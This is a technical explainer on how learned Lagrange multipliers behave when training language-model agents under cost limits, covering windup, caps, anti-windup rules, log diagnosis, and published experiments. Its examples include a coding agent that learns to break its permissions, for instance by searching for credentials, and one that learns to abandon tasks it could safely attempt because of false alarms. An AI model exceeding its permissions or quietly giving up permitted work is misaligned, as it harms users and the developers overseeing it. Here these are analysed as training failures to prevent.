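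| Group comparison, reward and cost standardised separately | rewards and costs have very different scales | the price of a violation varies between groups, and small score differences can count as violations |
| Group comparison, sum standardised | no learned multiplier is in use | λ also changes the weight of the reward, and may cancel |

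## Caps, windup and multiplier settings in practice

The multiplier λ keeps rising while the measured cost exceeds the limit, even if the agent cannot lower it. This happens when group standardisation cancels λ, or when the judge reports violations that did not occur. Control engineers call this build-up windup. The penalty stays above normal after the cause is gone, because λ must first fall by the amount it accumulated.

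### Why λ rises faster than it falls

A low cost limit makes windup worse. With d = 0.05 and K_I = 0.5, a batch in which the judge flags every episode raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A batch with no flagged episodes lowers it by only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so it can take 19 such batches to reverse that increase. With d = 0.005, it can take 199.

Suppose the coding agent has settled at its limit with λ at 0.25, and a change to the judge's prompt makes the judge flag 9.25 per cent of episodes whatever the agent does. The apparent excess of 0.0425 adds about 0.021 to λ per update, or about 2.1 over 100 updates. If someone then repairs the judge, λ takes at least 85 updates to return to 0.25, even if the judge flags no episodes in that time.

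In the two-number model, where the first violations are worth 0.30 each to the agent, violations stop about nine updates after the fault begins. Violations become worthwhile again only when λ drops below 0.30, 83 updates after the repair. A fault that would look like ordinary drift on a chart therefore makes the agent over-cautious for about 175 updates, more than half of a 300-update run. The agent's violation rate then rebounds to about 8.5 per cent.

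A brief but total failure of the judge can do as much harm. If the judge times out and the trainer counts each missing verdict as a violation, five updates add 2.4 to λ, and it takes 95 updates without violations to remove that increase. Leaving λ unchanged when verdicts are missing is safer.

The trainer can also clip the excess before it enters the update, for example at +0.05, so that λ never rises faster than it can fall. Five updates with a failed judge would then add only 0.125 to λ. Clipping discards part of the excess in every unusually bad batch, so with 32 episodes per batch the agent would settle at a violation rate of about 5.3 per cent instead of 5. It also slows the response to a real problem: if an agent starts with a violation rate of 30 per cent, λ would take ten updates to rise from zero to 0.25, instead of two. Clipping would not change the effect of the 9.25 per cent fault,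 because its excess is below the clipping level.

### Where to put the cap

A cap, λ_max, limits the damage from a false cost signal. With a cap of 1, λ would stop rising after about 35 updates with the faulty judge, and after the repair it would take 28 updates instead of 83 to fall below 0.30. The longest possible recovery is (λ_max − 0.30)/(K_I × d) updates, however long the fault lasted. For a cap of 10, that is 388 updates, more than the whole run, so a cap can be too high to help.

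With Han's limit of 0.10 and K_I = 0.5, λ can fall by at most 0.05 per update, or 4 over the 80 updates of training. If λ had reached its cap of 10, it could not have returned to zero within the run.

The trainer must clip the stored multiplier. If it clips only the penalty coefficient used in the policy step, the stored value keeps growing. In the example, the stored value would reach 2.38 while the coefficient stayed at 1. After the repair, the coefficient would remain at 1 for 55 updates, until the stored value fell to the cap, and recovery would then take the same 28 updates as before. This kind of cap limits the penalty but does not shorten the recovery. Lamb and colleagues clip the stored multiplier for this reason. They train on six budgets drawn equally often, and their derivation makes the coefficient six times the stored value, so capping the coefficient at 1 means clipping the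 stored value at one sixth.

If λ stays at its cap, the cost limit no longer affects the agent. This is the saturated state in Han's proposition. In the two-number model, a cap of 0.15 leaves the violation rate at 15 per cent, whether the developer set the limit at 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

### Choosing the cap from the reward

The reward scale offers a starting point for choosing the cap on λ. For the coding agent, a success with a violation scores below a clean failure once λ exceeds 1. A cap of 1 prevents this, and Lamb and colleagues choose their caps by the same rule. For other scales, the corresponding cap is the reward gap between success and failure divided by the largest possible episode cost.

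The rule suits a cost such as overspending, where a late success may still be worth something. It can also prevent the agent from meeting the limit. Suppose the agent can solve 12 per cent of its tasks only by breaking its permissions. Each violation it gives up loses one success, so it does better to keep violating at any λ below 1 and is indifferent at exactly 1. The violation rate can therefore stay at 12 per cent with λ at its cap. The multiplier needed to enforce a limit can also be well above 1, because an agent that learns caution may lose successes that involved no violation. The bold and timid agents in the first section differed by 30 points in success but only 10 points in violations, so the correct multiplier was 3.

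Some violations are bad enough that failing without one should rank above succeeding with one. If an unauthorised action could delete production data or send money, most developers would rather the agent gave up. A cap above 1 on λ allows this ranking but does not guarantee it, because dual ascent lowers λ whenever the measured cost is under the limit. Guaranteeing it requires a lower bound on λ, say 1.2, or a fixed penalty. Gate-Neg, one of the fixed rewards that Lamb and colleagues compare, gives −1 to every episode over budget, so a failure within budget always scores higher than a success over budget.

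A high multiplier λ is also risky when the judge makes mistakes. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per step flags 9.5 per cent of clean 100-step episodes but only 1 per cent of 10-step ones. On a task that the agent solves one time in five, a full attempt scores 0.2 − 0.095λ on average, and quitting at step 10 scores −0.01λ. Once λ exceeds about 2.3, quitting scores higher, and training teaches the agent to abandon hard tasks that it could have attempted safely. A reasonable cap would lie between the highest multiplier plausibly needed to enforce the limit and the multiplier at which quitting starts to score higher. If there is no gap between the two, the judge needs improving first.

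### Rescaled, softmax and logarithmic multipliers

Several other forms keep a large multiplier from overwhelming the policy step. Stooke and colleagues found that a large λ could change the policy's parameters too much in one update, so they divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost are then 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. This limits the size of the step, but one unit of cost still offsets λ units of reward. As λ goes from 10 to 100, the weight on cost rises only from 0.91 to 0.99, but the weight on reward drops from 0.09 to 0.01, and the agent almost stops learning its task. Dividing by 1 + λ may also matter less with Adam, which already adjusts for the overall size of the gradient.

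With several constraints, a softmax does the same job. It turns a set of unrestricted numbers, one for the reward (z_R) and one for each constraint (z_k), into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight of constraint k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + the sum of exp(z) over all constraints)

Girgis and colleagues take this softmax form from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021). They use it because it lets one constraint dominate the update if necessary without making training unstable. The ratio of constraint k's weight to the reward's weight is exp(z_k − z_R), which has no upper bound. Raising z for one constraint shrinks the weights of all the other constraints but leaves their ratios to the reward's weight unchanged. With a single constraint, the softmax is the same as dividing by 1 + λ and storing the logarithm of λ.

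In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) hold the separate components of a composite reward at thresholds and bound the multipliers. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, is a simple way to bound a multiplier smoothly. The multiplier λ then cannot exceed its maximum, but z can still keep growing, which is windup. If the trainer follows the gradient through the sigmoid instead of adding the constraint violation to z directly, each step also shrinks as λ nears its maximum, which slows both its rise and its recovery.

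When the trainer stores the logarithm of λ, the details of the update matter too. The optimistic method of Li and colleagues adds the excess cost to ln λ. Safe RLHF instead takes a gradient step on ln λ, which brings in an extra factor of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + K_I × λ × (measured cost − d)

The next table shows how each rule responds to the same fault, in which the judge reads 9.25 per cent for 100 updates and then recovers. Every rule starts at λ = 0.25 with K_I = 0.5, and the agent commits no violations until λ is back below 0.30.

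| Rule | λ when the fault ends | Further updates until λ is below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| additive, no cap | 2.38 | 83 |
| additive, clipping only the price at 1 | 1.00 | 83 |
| additive, clipping the stored value at 1 | 1.00 | 28 |
| sigmoid with a maximum of 1, excess added to z | 0.74 | 75 |
| excess added to ln λ | 2.09 | 78 |
| gradient step on ln λ | 0.53 | 58 |

The gradient step on ln λ looks good here only because λ was small. It changes λ at a rate proportional to λ squared, so if the fault continued, λ would pass 5 after about 180 updates and 50 about ten updates later. For the same reason, it is slow when λ starts near zero. With a steady violation rate of 30 per cent, it would take about 770 updates to raise λ from 0.01 to 0.25, while plain dual ascent would take two. A developer who uses this form needs both a cap and a starting value well above zero.

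### Two anti-windup laws

Control engineering has a standard remedy for windup. The controller compares the output it calculated with the output it could actually apply, and feeds the difference back into the running total. SPPID, the continuous-time framework of Centorrino and colleagues, includes such a law for upper limits on a cost. In this section's notation, with I for the running total and k for a gain, it is:

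λ = max(0, I + K_P × excess)

I changes at the rate k × (λ − I)

When λ is above zero, the second line becomes k × K_P × excess, which is ordinary integral control. When the floor holds λ at zero, it becomes −kI, and the total decays towards zero. Centorrino and colleagues address downward windup, in which a long period of compliance without a floor would push the total far below zero and make the controller react late to new violations. They prove that under their law a total that starts at or above zero never becomes negative.

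Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, arrive at almost the same rule from the augmented Lagrangian. They store a multiplier u, calculate a price from it for the policy step, and then move u part of the way towards that price:

price = max(0, u + ρ × excess)

u ← u + β × (price − u), with β between 0 and 1

Here ρ is the penalty strength, whereas in the two-number model it was the value of a violation. With β = 1, the applied multiplier replaces u completely, as in the classical augmented Lagrangian, so all of its sampling error enters u. A smaller β passes on only part of that error. As long as the applied multiplier is positive, this is PI control with K_P = ρ and K_I = βρ. Setting ρ = 1 and β = 0.5 gives the same gains that damped the two-number model well in the section on PID control.

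Liu and colleagues list three behaviours that follow from the formula. The stored multiplier rises with a violation, stays at zero while an inactive constraint remains satisfied, and falls from its old value once a constraint is satisfied by a wide enough margin. They call the last behaviour stale-memory release. It hardly reduces windup for the coding agent, because it begins only when u is below ρ times the unused part of the limit, which can be at most 0.05. With u at 2.38, ρ would have to be about 48, and the sampling error of a 32-episode batch would then move the effective multiplier by about 1.9 at every update. Even after the release begins, u falls no faster than under plain dual ascent with K_I = βρ. The release is an advantage over rules that respond only to violations and never lower the multiplier, which is the comparison Liu and colleagues make.

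Their optional scaling of ρ needs similar care. It divides a base value by the typical size of the recent excess, so that constraints measured in large numbers do not dominate those measured in small ones. With a single constraint, this raises the loop's gain as the loop settles. An excess of 0.25 at the start of training multiplies the base value by 4, and a filtered error of 0.016 near the limit multiplies it by about 60. Unless the upper bound on ρ is tight, the gain is therefore highest near the limit, where the loop is most likely to oscillate according to the earlier calculations.

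The convergence proof assumes a strongly convex objective, linear constraints and shrinking step sizes. Liu and colleagues tested the method on allocation, pricing and fair-ranking problems, but not on a reinforcement-learning agent with long episodes. They report smaller fluctuations in the multipliers and smaller constraint violations than with standard updates.

Both laws deal with the floor at zero, but the same feedback also works at a cap. If the trainer clips the multiplier between 0 and λ_max and moves the stored total towards the clipped multiplier, the total cannot pass the cap. With K_P = 1, k = 0.5 and a cap of 1, the coding agent would recover from the faulty judge in about 26 updates, compared with 28 if the trainer only clipped the stored total. Without a proportional term, there is therefore little reason to adopt the more complicated rule.

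### Starting values, delays and published settings

Starting the multiplier λ at its correct value instead of zero penalises the agent from the beginning but does not prevent the first overshoot. In the two-number model, when the agent begins with a violation rate of 30 per cent, λ rises to 0.71 if it starts at zero and to 0.73 if it starts at the correct 0.25, because violations take time to fall and λ accumulates the excess meanwhile. The better start does reduce the number of excess violating episodes before the violation rate first reaches the limit, from about 280 to about 190 with batches of 200.

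To avoid the overshoot, the trainer has to delay the first multiplier update. If it holds λ at 0.25 for 31 updates, the violation rate falls to within one point of the limit, and λ then overshoots by only about 0.02. But the violation rate falls more slowly, which allows about 480 excess violating episodes during the delay. A delay therefore suits training in a sealed environment, where violations do no real harm, and only if the developer has a good estimate of λ from earlier runs with fixed penalties. If λ starts at zero, a delay only postpones enforcement of the constraint.

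Published settings differ widely:

| Work | Start and step size | Bounds | Smoothing of the cost | When λ moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, dual ascent | starts at 0, K_I varied over several orders of magnitude, including 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | floor at 0, no cap | none | once per batch, before the policy step |
| Kwon and colleagues | λ_max divided by the largest budget | 0 to λ_max | none | after every episode |
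| Han | K_I = 0.5 | 0 to 10 | moving average, coefficient 0.3 | after every policy step |
| Lamb and colleagues | starts at 0 | price between 0 and 1, or 0 and 0.5 | none | after the policy step, for the budgets in that batch |

These step sizes depend on the units of the cost, as PID gains do. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their training settings, and using their K_I without that scaling would make the feedback loop stronger.

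A more useful figure is the furthest λ can fall during a run, which is K_I × d × the number of updates. This is 7.5 for the coding agent over 300 updates, 4 for Han, and between 0.2 and 1.0 for *SafeDojo*, the robot-arm study in which results depended heavily on the starting multiplier. In the shortest of the *SafeDojo* runs, a multiplier that started 0.3 too high could not have fallen to the right value even if no simulated episode had carried any risk of contact.

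Smoothing also needs a starting value. If a moving average of the cost starts at zero and gives the newest batch a weight of 0.3, an agent with a violation rate of 30 per cent has an average of only 9 per cent after the first batch. An agent exactly at a 5 per cent limit has an average of 1.5 per cent, so λ falls when it should not change. Starting the average at the first batch's cost avoids this. Liu and colleagues instead smooth the excess over the limit and start it at zero, the correct value for an agent exactly at its limit.

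### Reading the logs

For each update, the trainer should log the raw measured cost, the number of episodes behind it, any smoothed cost, the stored multiplier, and the penalty weight used in the policy step. It should also log the task reward, the average episode length, and the share of groups with both clean and violating attempts. Humans should label a small sample of episodes at regular intervals, because the other logged values don't show the true violation rate.

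Most problems leave a recognisable pattern in the cost and the multiplier:

| Problem | Measured cost | Stored multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| oscillation | crosses the limit again and again at similar intervals | rises and falls about a quarter of a cycle later |
| windup, building | stays above the limit | climbs steadily |
| windup, unwinding | stays far below the limit, often at zero | falls in a straight line |
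| saturation | stays above the limit | flat at the cap |
| inactive constraint | stays below the limit | flat at zero |

Without smoothing or clipping, the slope of λ equals K_I times the apparent excess, so the slope reveals the apparent excess. In the coding example, if λ falls by exactly 0.025 per update, the judge is flagging nothing.

A steady climb in λ has two main explanations, which human-labelled episodes can distinguish. If people find few violations, the judge is raising false alarms, and a higher cap would only make the agent more cautious. If they find many, the penalty is not changing the policy. The trainer can then calculate the advantages for one saved batch at the current λ and at double that value. If the advantages are the same, group standardisation has cancelled the multiplier. If they differ but few groups contain both clean and violating attempts, the penalty provides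 too little training signal. If neither applies, the cap may be too low, or the agent may be unable to learn a policy that meets the limit. When the constraint is inactive, the same labels can help distinguish a safe agent from a judge that misses violations.

Oscillation is harder to recognise at a low limit, because even an ordinary cycle looks much like windup, with a short burst of violations and a long spell without any. The length of that spell helps to distinguish them. In the two-number model, a normal start from λ = 0 led to 17 updates without violations, while the faulty judge led to about 175.

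A regular cycle can come from the order of the tasks rather than from the multiplier. If the trainer goes through 960 tasks in a fixed order, 32 per update, a cluster of tasks that encourage the agent to break its permissions recurs every 30 updates, close to the 28-update cycle that the model predicts for K_I = 0.5. Halving K_I shows which is the cause, because it should lengthen a cycle caused by the feedback loop (to about 40 updates in the model) but will leave one caused by task order at 30.

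## Learned multipliers compared with fixed penalties

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for each violation throughout training. It keeps no running total, so it cannot wind up, and it does not adjust to the measured cost, so it cannot cause the oscillations described above. A learned multiplier is therefore worth using only if it finds a better penalty than the developer could have chosen, or changes the penalty at useful times. Few experiments with language models directly test whether it does either.

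### Tool-using agents on a budget

The experiments by Lamb and colleagues come closest to the coding agent. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to complete tasks within a stated budget. In AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, and the budget limits its turns, app calls or tokens. In BabyAI, the agent moves through a grid described in text, and the budget limits its turns. The prompt states the budget, and after every turn the environment reports how much remains. They trained each model under each of these four budgets, for a total of eight experiments.

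An episode has a cost of 1 if it exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise, and the cost limit is 0.05, as for the coding agent. A program counts the turns, calls and tokens exactly, so the experiments show how a multiplier behaves over episodes of up to 50 turns when the cost measurements are free of a judge's errors.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards. The next table shows five of them for an episode that exceeds its budget by half. In the two learned versions, Rate and Dual, λ is the penalty for exceeding the budget by any amount. The trainer learns a separate λ for each of the six training budgets. λ is at most 1 in Rate and 0.5 in Dual, which also subtracts up to 0.5 depending on the size of the overrun.

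| Reward | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success, over by half | Failure, over by half | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual (learned) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 − λ | −0.25 − λ | 2.92 points |
| Gate (fixed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg (fixed) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate (learned) | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ | −λ | 7.46 |
| Linear-Mag (fixed) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

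The shortfall is how far the share of episodes that solve the task within budget falls below the share under the best reward at the same budget, averaged over all budgets and experiments.

Dual's lead over Gate is only 0.41 points, which is weak evidence that Dual is better. Each share on AppWorld comes from 672 episodes, so its standard error can be as high as 1.9 points. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single training run, and when Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag three times in one setting, the shares differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Gate, which withholds the reward from any episode over budget, was also within two points of the best reward slightly more often than Dual (39.8 per cent compared with 38.8 per cent).

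Other fixed rewards did better on particular measures. Sigmoid-Gate, whose penalty grows smoothly with the overrun, ranked first at individual budgets about twice as often as Dual. Gate-Neg generally kept the most episodes within budget but solved fewer tasks, perhaps because the agent became hesitant near the limit.

### Why Rate did worse

Lamb and colleagues attribute Rate's weakness to groups in which all eight attempts at a task exceed the budget. Such a group provides no cost signal, and if all eight attempts also fail, the agent learns nothing from it. These groups can be common early in training when the budget is tight. With Dual, the agent still learns from them because a large overrun is penalised more than a small one.

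This explains why Dual did better than Rate, but not why Gate did, because Gate also gives every attempt in such a group the same score. Gate's advantage more likely comes from groups in which every attempt exceeds the budget but some succeed. Gate gives all of these attempts zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Rate scores each success one point above each failure, whatever the value of λ, and so trains the agent to succeed by overspending.

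Rate's penalty also starts at zero. For the larger model, λ rises by at most 0.057 per update, so it needs at least 18 updates to reach its cap of 1. Until then, a success over budget scores higher than a failure within budget. Dual has the same slow start, but it penalizes the size of the overrun from the first update.

### Whether the penalty had to move

Linear-Mag is Dual without the learned λ, and it did 11 points worse. This is good evidence that the agents needed a penalty for exceeding the budget at all, as well as one for the size of the overrun. But it does not show that the λ penalty had to change during training, because no run combined the size penalty with a constant λ, such as 0.4.

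In the larger model, λ could fall only slowly. Each batch contained eight groups, and each group drew one of the six budgets at random, so any given budget was missing from about 23 per cent of batches, and its λ did not change in those updates. When the budget was present, λ could fall by at most 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.36 over all 120 updates. If Dual's λ reached its cap of 0.5 early on, it would have acted much like a fixed penalty for the rest of the run. The smaller model used a step four times as large for 80 updates, which allowed a fall of up to 0.96.

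Lamb and colleagues do not publish curves of λ, so how it changed during training is unknown. A direct test would repeat each run with every λ fixed at its average value from the learned run. If the results were the same, learning the multipliers would have served only to find suitable penalty weights.

λ is also harder to interpret because the trainer discards some of the data with negative advantages to keep such data to at most a quarter of the batch. This changes the balance between encouraging good episodes and discouraging bad ones, so a given λ may have less effect than its size suggests.

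The capped multipliers do not guarantee the 5 per cent target, and Lamb and colleagues advise enforcing a strict budget with a cutoff. A cutoff works for tokens because a program can stop the agent once it has used its last one. For the coding agent, a cutoff after the violation would come too late because the agent would already have read the credentials file.

### Token limits on mathematical reasoning

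*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a learned multiplier with fixed penalties, which the agent experiments do not, but it uses single responses to mathematics problems. It limits the average response length and updates λ by dual ascent, capping λ and measuring the excess length as a fraction of the budget.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, they then replaced the learned λ with constants. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

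| λ during training | Correct answers | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| learned | 47.1% | 1,643 |

(The responses exceed the budget here because the tests allowed 32,000 tokens, whereas training stopped each response at about 4,000.)

At a similar length, the learned multiplier gave 5.5 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed penalty of 0.05. The likely reason is that λ falls once the average length is within the budget, and at zero the model trains on correctness alone. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding shorter responses even after the model has met the budget. This result is the best evidence so far for adjusting the multiplier during training, although the sweep included only three nonzero fixed penalties, none between 0.01 and 0.05, and the results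 have no error bars.

With the smallest penalty, λ = 0.001, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with no penalty, even though a response of 4,000 tokens loses only 0.003 of its reward. This may be noise, but group standardisation could also explain it. Liu and colleagues standardise the sum of reward and penalty, so in groups where all responses are correct or all are wrong, λ cancels and a penalty of 0.001 has as strong an effect as one of 0.05.

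The same cancellation may explain why the step size, K_I, hardly mattered. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, Liu and colleagues varied K_I from 0.001 to 0.01. Final accuracy stayed between 47.6 and 48.3 per cent, and average length stayed between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. They conclude that the method is robust to the step size. But if λ cancels in many groups, the exact values of both λ and K_I would matter less.

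A limit on average length is also easier to control than a low limit on violations. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, λ can rise at most three times as fast as it can fall. With the coding agent's 5 per cent violation limit, it can rise 19 times as fast. The quick fall in λ that probably helped in these experiments would therefore be much slower for the coding agent.

### A collapse that the final scores hid

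LACONIC updates the multiplier using the average response length, but its policy step penalises only tokens beyond the budget. Liu and colleagues adopted this split because penalising the full length made training unstable. In a test with another 1.5-billion-parameter model and a budget of 550 tokens, penalising the full length cut accuracy during training from 40 to 8 per cent, and the average response shrank to fewer than ten tokens.

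The model later recovered, and after 350 updates it answered 37.2 per cent of the benchmark questions correctly, the same as with the stable version. A developer who looked only at the final model would have missed the collapse.

The full penalty rewards a response for becoming shorter even when it is already well within the budget. Group standardisation probably made this worse. In a group where every answer is wrong, the responses' rewards differ only because of length, so the shortest response gets the highest advantage. As responses get shorter, more answers are wrong, and this happens in more groups. The clipped cost is zero for all responses within the budget, so it doesn't reward making them even shorter.

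The change weakens the theoretical guarantees because the policy step no longer uses the exact Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues prove that their idealised updates meet the length limit and lose at most the ratio of the budget to the maximum length in reward. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, that allows accuracy to fall by 25 percentage points, so the bound offers little practical reassurance, as they acknowledge. Their convergence proof also requires every policy step to find the exact optimum and the multiplier step size to be small enough. In the two-number model, the step-size condition becomes K_I ≤ κ. Above that limit, λ overshoots when the trainer completes each policy step.

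### Learned costs and preference data

In both sets of experiments above, a program calculated the cost. Safe RLHF, a 2023 project whose method later work on language models followed, instead used learned models to score helpfulness and harm, and adjusted λ while training the policy with PPO.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) offer a version that needs less memory. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. They first train a model on comparisons of helpfulness, then train another on comparisons of harm, with λ setting how much harm counts. Their main versions fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and trains for 20 more updates, adjusting λ with a cost model from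 the Safe RLHF project.

In the adaptive run, λ first rose because the cost was above the limit, then fell when the cost dropped below it. The run's 20 updates cover only this one rise and fall, which is too little to tell whether λ would have settled or kept oscillating.

Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version did much better than the fixed λ = 2 version it started from. But it also had 20 more updates and fresh responses scored by the cost model. No control run continued for 20 updates with λ still at 2, so the gain may not come from changing the multiplier.

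The appendix also contradicts the claim that adapting λ helped. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, it gives these results (higher is better for both):

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| fixed λ = 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| adaptive, limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| adaptive, limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| adaptive, limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

The fixed version performs far better than the adaptive version at its recommended limit of 1.495. Raising that limit by 0.005 changes helpfulness by 5.7 points, almost as much as the next increase of 0.1 does. This suggests that the results of the short runs depended heavily on chance. Unless the runs behind these tables differed from the main ones in some unstated way, the experiment does not support either choice of λ.

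The Safe RLHF scores also don't show whether learned multipliers work better than fixed penalties. Its Beaver-v3 model, trained with a learned multiplier, did better than all the versions by Du and colleagues on a set of safety questions, but worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Beaver-v3 also used a different algorithm, separate reward and cost models, and much more memory, any of which could explain the differences in score.

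As of October 2026, no published work appears to train a tool-using language-model agent with a learned safety cost and a Lagrange multiplier. The agent experiments by Lamb and colleagues use exact costs, while the language-model experiments with learned costs use single responses. There is therefore no published curve of λ from training that combines long episodes, tool calls and a fallible judge.

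### What a fixed penalty gives up

Some developers of large models already control their models' resource use with fixed penalties. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers train agents at several levels of effort with a step penalty like Gate-Neg's, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers use one that grows linearly with cost.

A fixed penalty with the right value also reaches the required violation rate faster than a learned multiplier. In the two-number model, the violation rate under a fixed λ settles at (ρ − λ)/κ, where ρ is the value of the first violations to the agent and κ is the curvature of the frontier. With ρ = 0.30 and κ = 1, a penalty of 0.25 gives the required rate of 5 per cent. An agent that starts at 30 per cent comes within one percentage point of that rate after 31 updates and never overshoots, while dual ascent with K_I = 0.5 takes 85 updates.

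But the developer no longer sets the violation rate directly. In this example, a penalty 0.05 too low doubles the rate to 10 per cent. Finding the right penalty takes several training runs, and the right value can change when the agent discovers a new way to earn reward. Du and colleagues make a similar criticism of SACPO, an earlier method that needs the correct multiplier in advance. Its error bound includes the gap between the multiplier it uses and the correct one, and nothing limits that gap.

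The two approaches also respond differently to a faulty judge. The following table compares them in the two-number model after each has settled:

| Situation | True violation rate, fixed λ = 0.25 | True violation rate, learned λ |
|---|---|---|
| judge makes no errors | 5% | 5% |
| violations become worth 0.05 more to the agent | 10% | 5% |
| judge detects 90% of violations and flags 5% of clean episodes | 8.75% | 0% |
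| judge detects 50% of violations and raises no false alarms | 17.5% | 10% |

With a fixed λ, the effective penalty is λ times the difference between the rates at which the judge flags violating and clean episodes. In the third row, this is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21. False alarms that occur equally often whatever the agent does weaken this penalty a little but do not increase it, whereas with a learned multiplier they use up the whole limit.

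Missed violations do more damage under a fixed penalty than under a learned multiplier. If the judge misses half of them, the effective fixed penalty halves to 0.125. A learned multiplier rises to compensate, although the true violation rate can still reach twice the limit. A developer therefore has more reason to fix λ when the judge mainly raises false alarms than when it mainly misses violations.

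### Switching between reward and cost

A trainer can also enforce a limit without a multiplier. At each policy step, the CRPO method improves only the reward if the measured cost is within the limit plus a tolerance, and otherwise reduces only the cost.

This rule cannot wind up, because nothing accumulates between updates. After a long fault in the judge, the first normal batch restores normal training. But the rule is as abrupt as a multiplier with a very large step size, and such step sizes lowered returns in the Safety Gym experiments by Stooke and colleagues.

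In the two-number model, suppose the policy's step size is 0.1, as before, and each cost step pushes against violations with a strength of 1. Starting from zero, two reward steps raise the violation rate to 3 and then 5.7 per cent. The next step reduces the cost and returns the rate to zero, and the cycle repeats even when the cost is known exactly. The violation rate averages 2.9 per cent, below the permitted 5. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow the training.

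Sampling error also makes the trainer sometimes choose the wrong kind of step. With 32 episodes per batch, no tolerance and a true rate of exactly 5 per cent, the measured rate is above the limit 48 per cent of the time, so the kind of step the trainer takes depends on chance. A tolerance reduces unnecessary cost steps but lets the agent exceed its limit. A step that ignores the reward is also risky for a language-model agent, because the easiest way to avoid violations may be to stop attempting the task.

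### Judging each response separately

CGPO, a method for language models from *The Perfect Blend* (2024), also uses no dual variables. The simplest reward of this general kind is Gate, which evaluates each episode separately. Gate has no batch average to measure and no λ to adjust, so sampling error and stale costs cannot make a multiplier oscillate.

With Gate, the developer cannot set a target violation rate such as 5 per cent. Every violation forfeits the reward, and how often the agent still commits one depends on what it gains from it. Gate also gives the agent no reason to avoid a violation in an episode that will fail anyway, since the score is zero with or without one. This is a serious gap for the coding agent, which loses no reward by searching for credentials when it is stuck on a task.

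Gate has an advantage when the judge raises false alarms on long episodes. In the earlier example, with one success in five attempts and false alarms on 9.5 per cent of clean episodes, the agent learned to quit early under a high multiplier. Under Gate, a full attempt scores 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.18 on average and quitting scores zero, so the reward still favours trying. Gate-Neg loses some of this advantage because a false alarm deducts a point even when the attempt would have failed.

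### Solving for λ before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) remove the feedback between multiplier and policy by calculating λ before they train the constrained policy. According to Du and colleagues, the method needs only responses from the starting model.

It relies on the penalty for moving away from that model, whose strength is β. For any λ, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is known exactly. It gives each response its original probability multiplied by a weight,

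exp((R − λC)/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The developer can therefore collect responses once, score their reward and cost, and calculate the average cost that the best policy would have at any λ. A simple search finds the λ at which this average equals the limit. The function to minimise is convex in λ, so the search has no false solutions.

Suppose the starting agent violates its permissions in 30 per cent of episodes, a violation always adds 0.3 to the reward, and β is 0.1. To reduce the rate to 5 per cent, the odds of a violation must fall from 0.43 to 0.053. The weights achieve this at λ = 0.51, which training then uses as a fixed penalty.

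The calculation removes the oscillation, the windup and the delay, but it depends on how the starting model behaves. With β = 0.1, a successful episode has about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of a failed one. If the agent rarely succeeds before training, a few successful episodes determine λ. If a useful violation never appears among them, the calculation leaves out its value to the agent. Errors in the cost model also carry over to λ. The method's guarantee assumes that the best policy meets the limit according to that cost model, an assumption Du and colleagues consider hard to verify.

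A finite training run may not reach the ideal policy either, in which case the calculated λ gives the wrong violation rate. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several rounds and analyses the error that arises because a real model cannot represent every policy. Recalculating λ from a newly trained policy could correct some of the first estimate's errors, but it would bring back a slow form of the feedback loop.

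A more basic limitation for agents is that the formula needs a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which agent training often leaves out. Lamb and colleagues, for example, used none. Adding one would make it possible to calculate λ, but a strong penalty would keep the agent close to its original behaviour, and a weak one would make the estimate depend on even fewer episodes.
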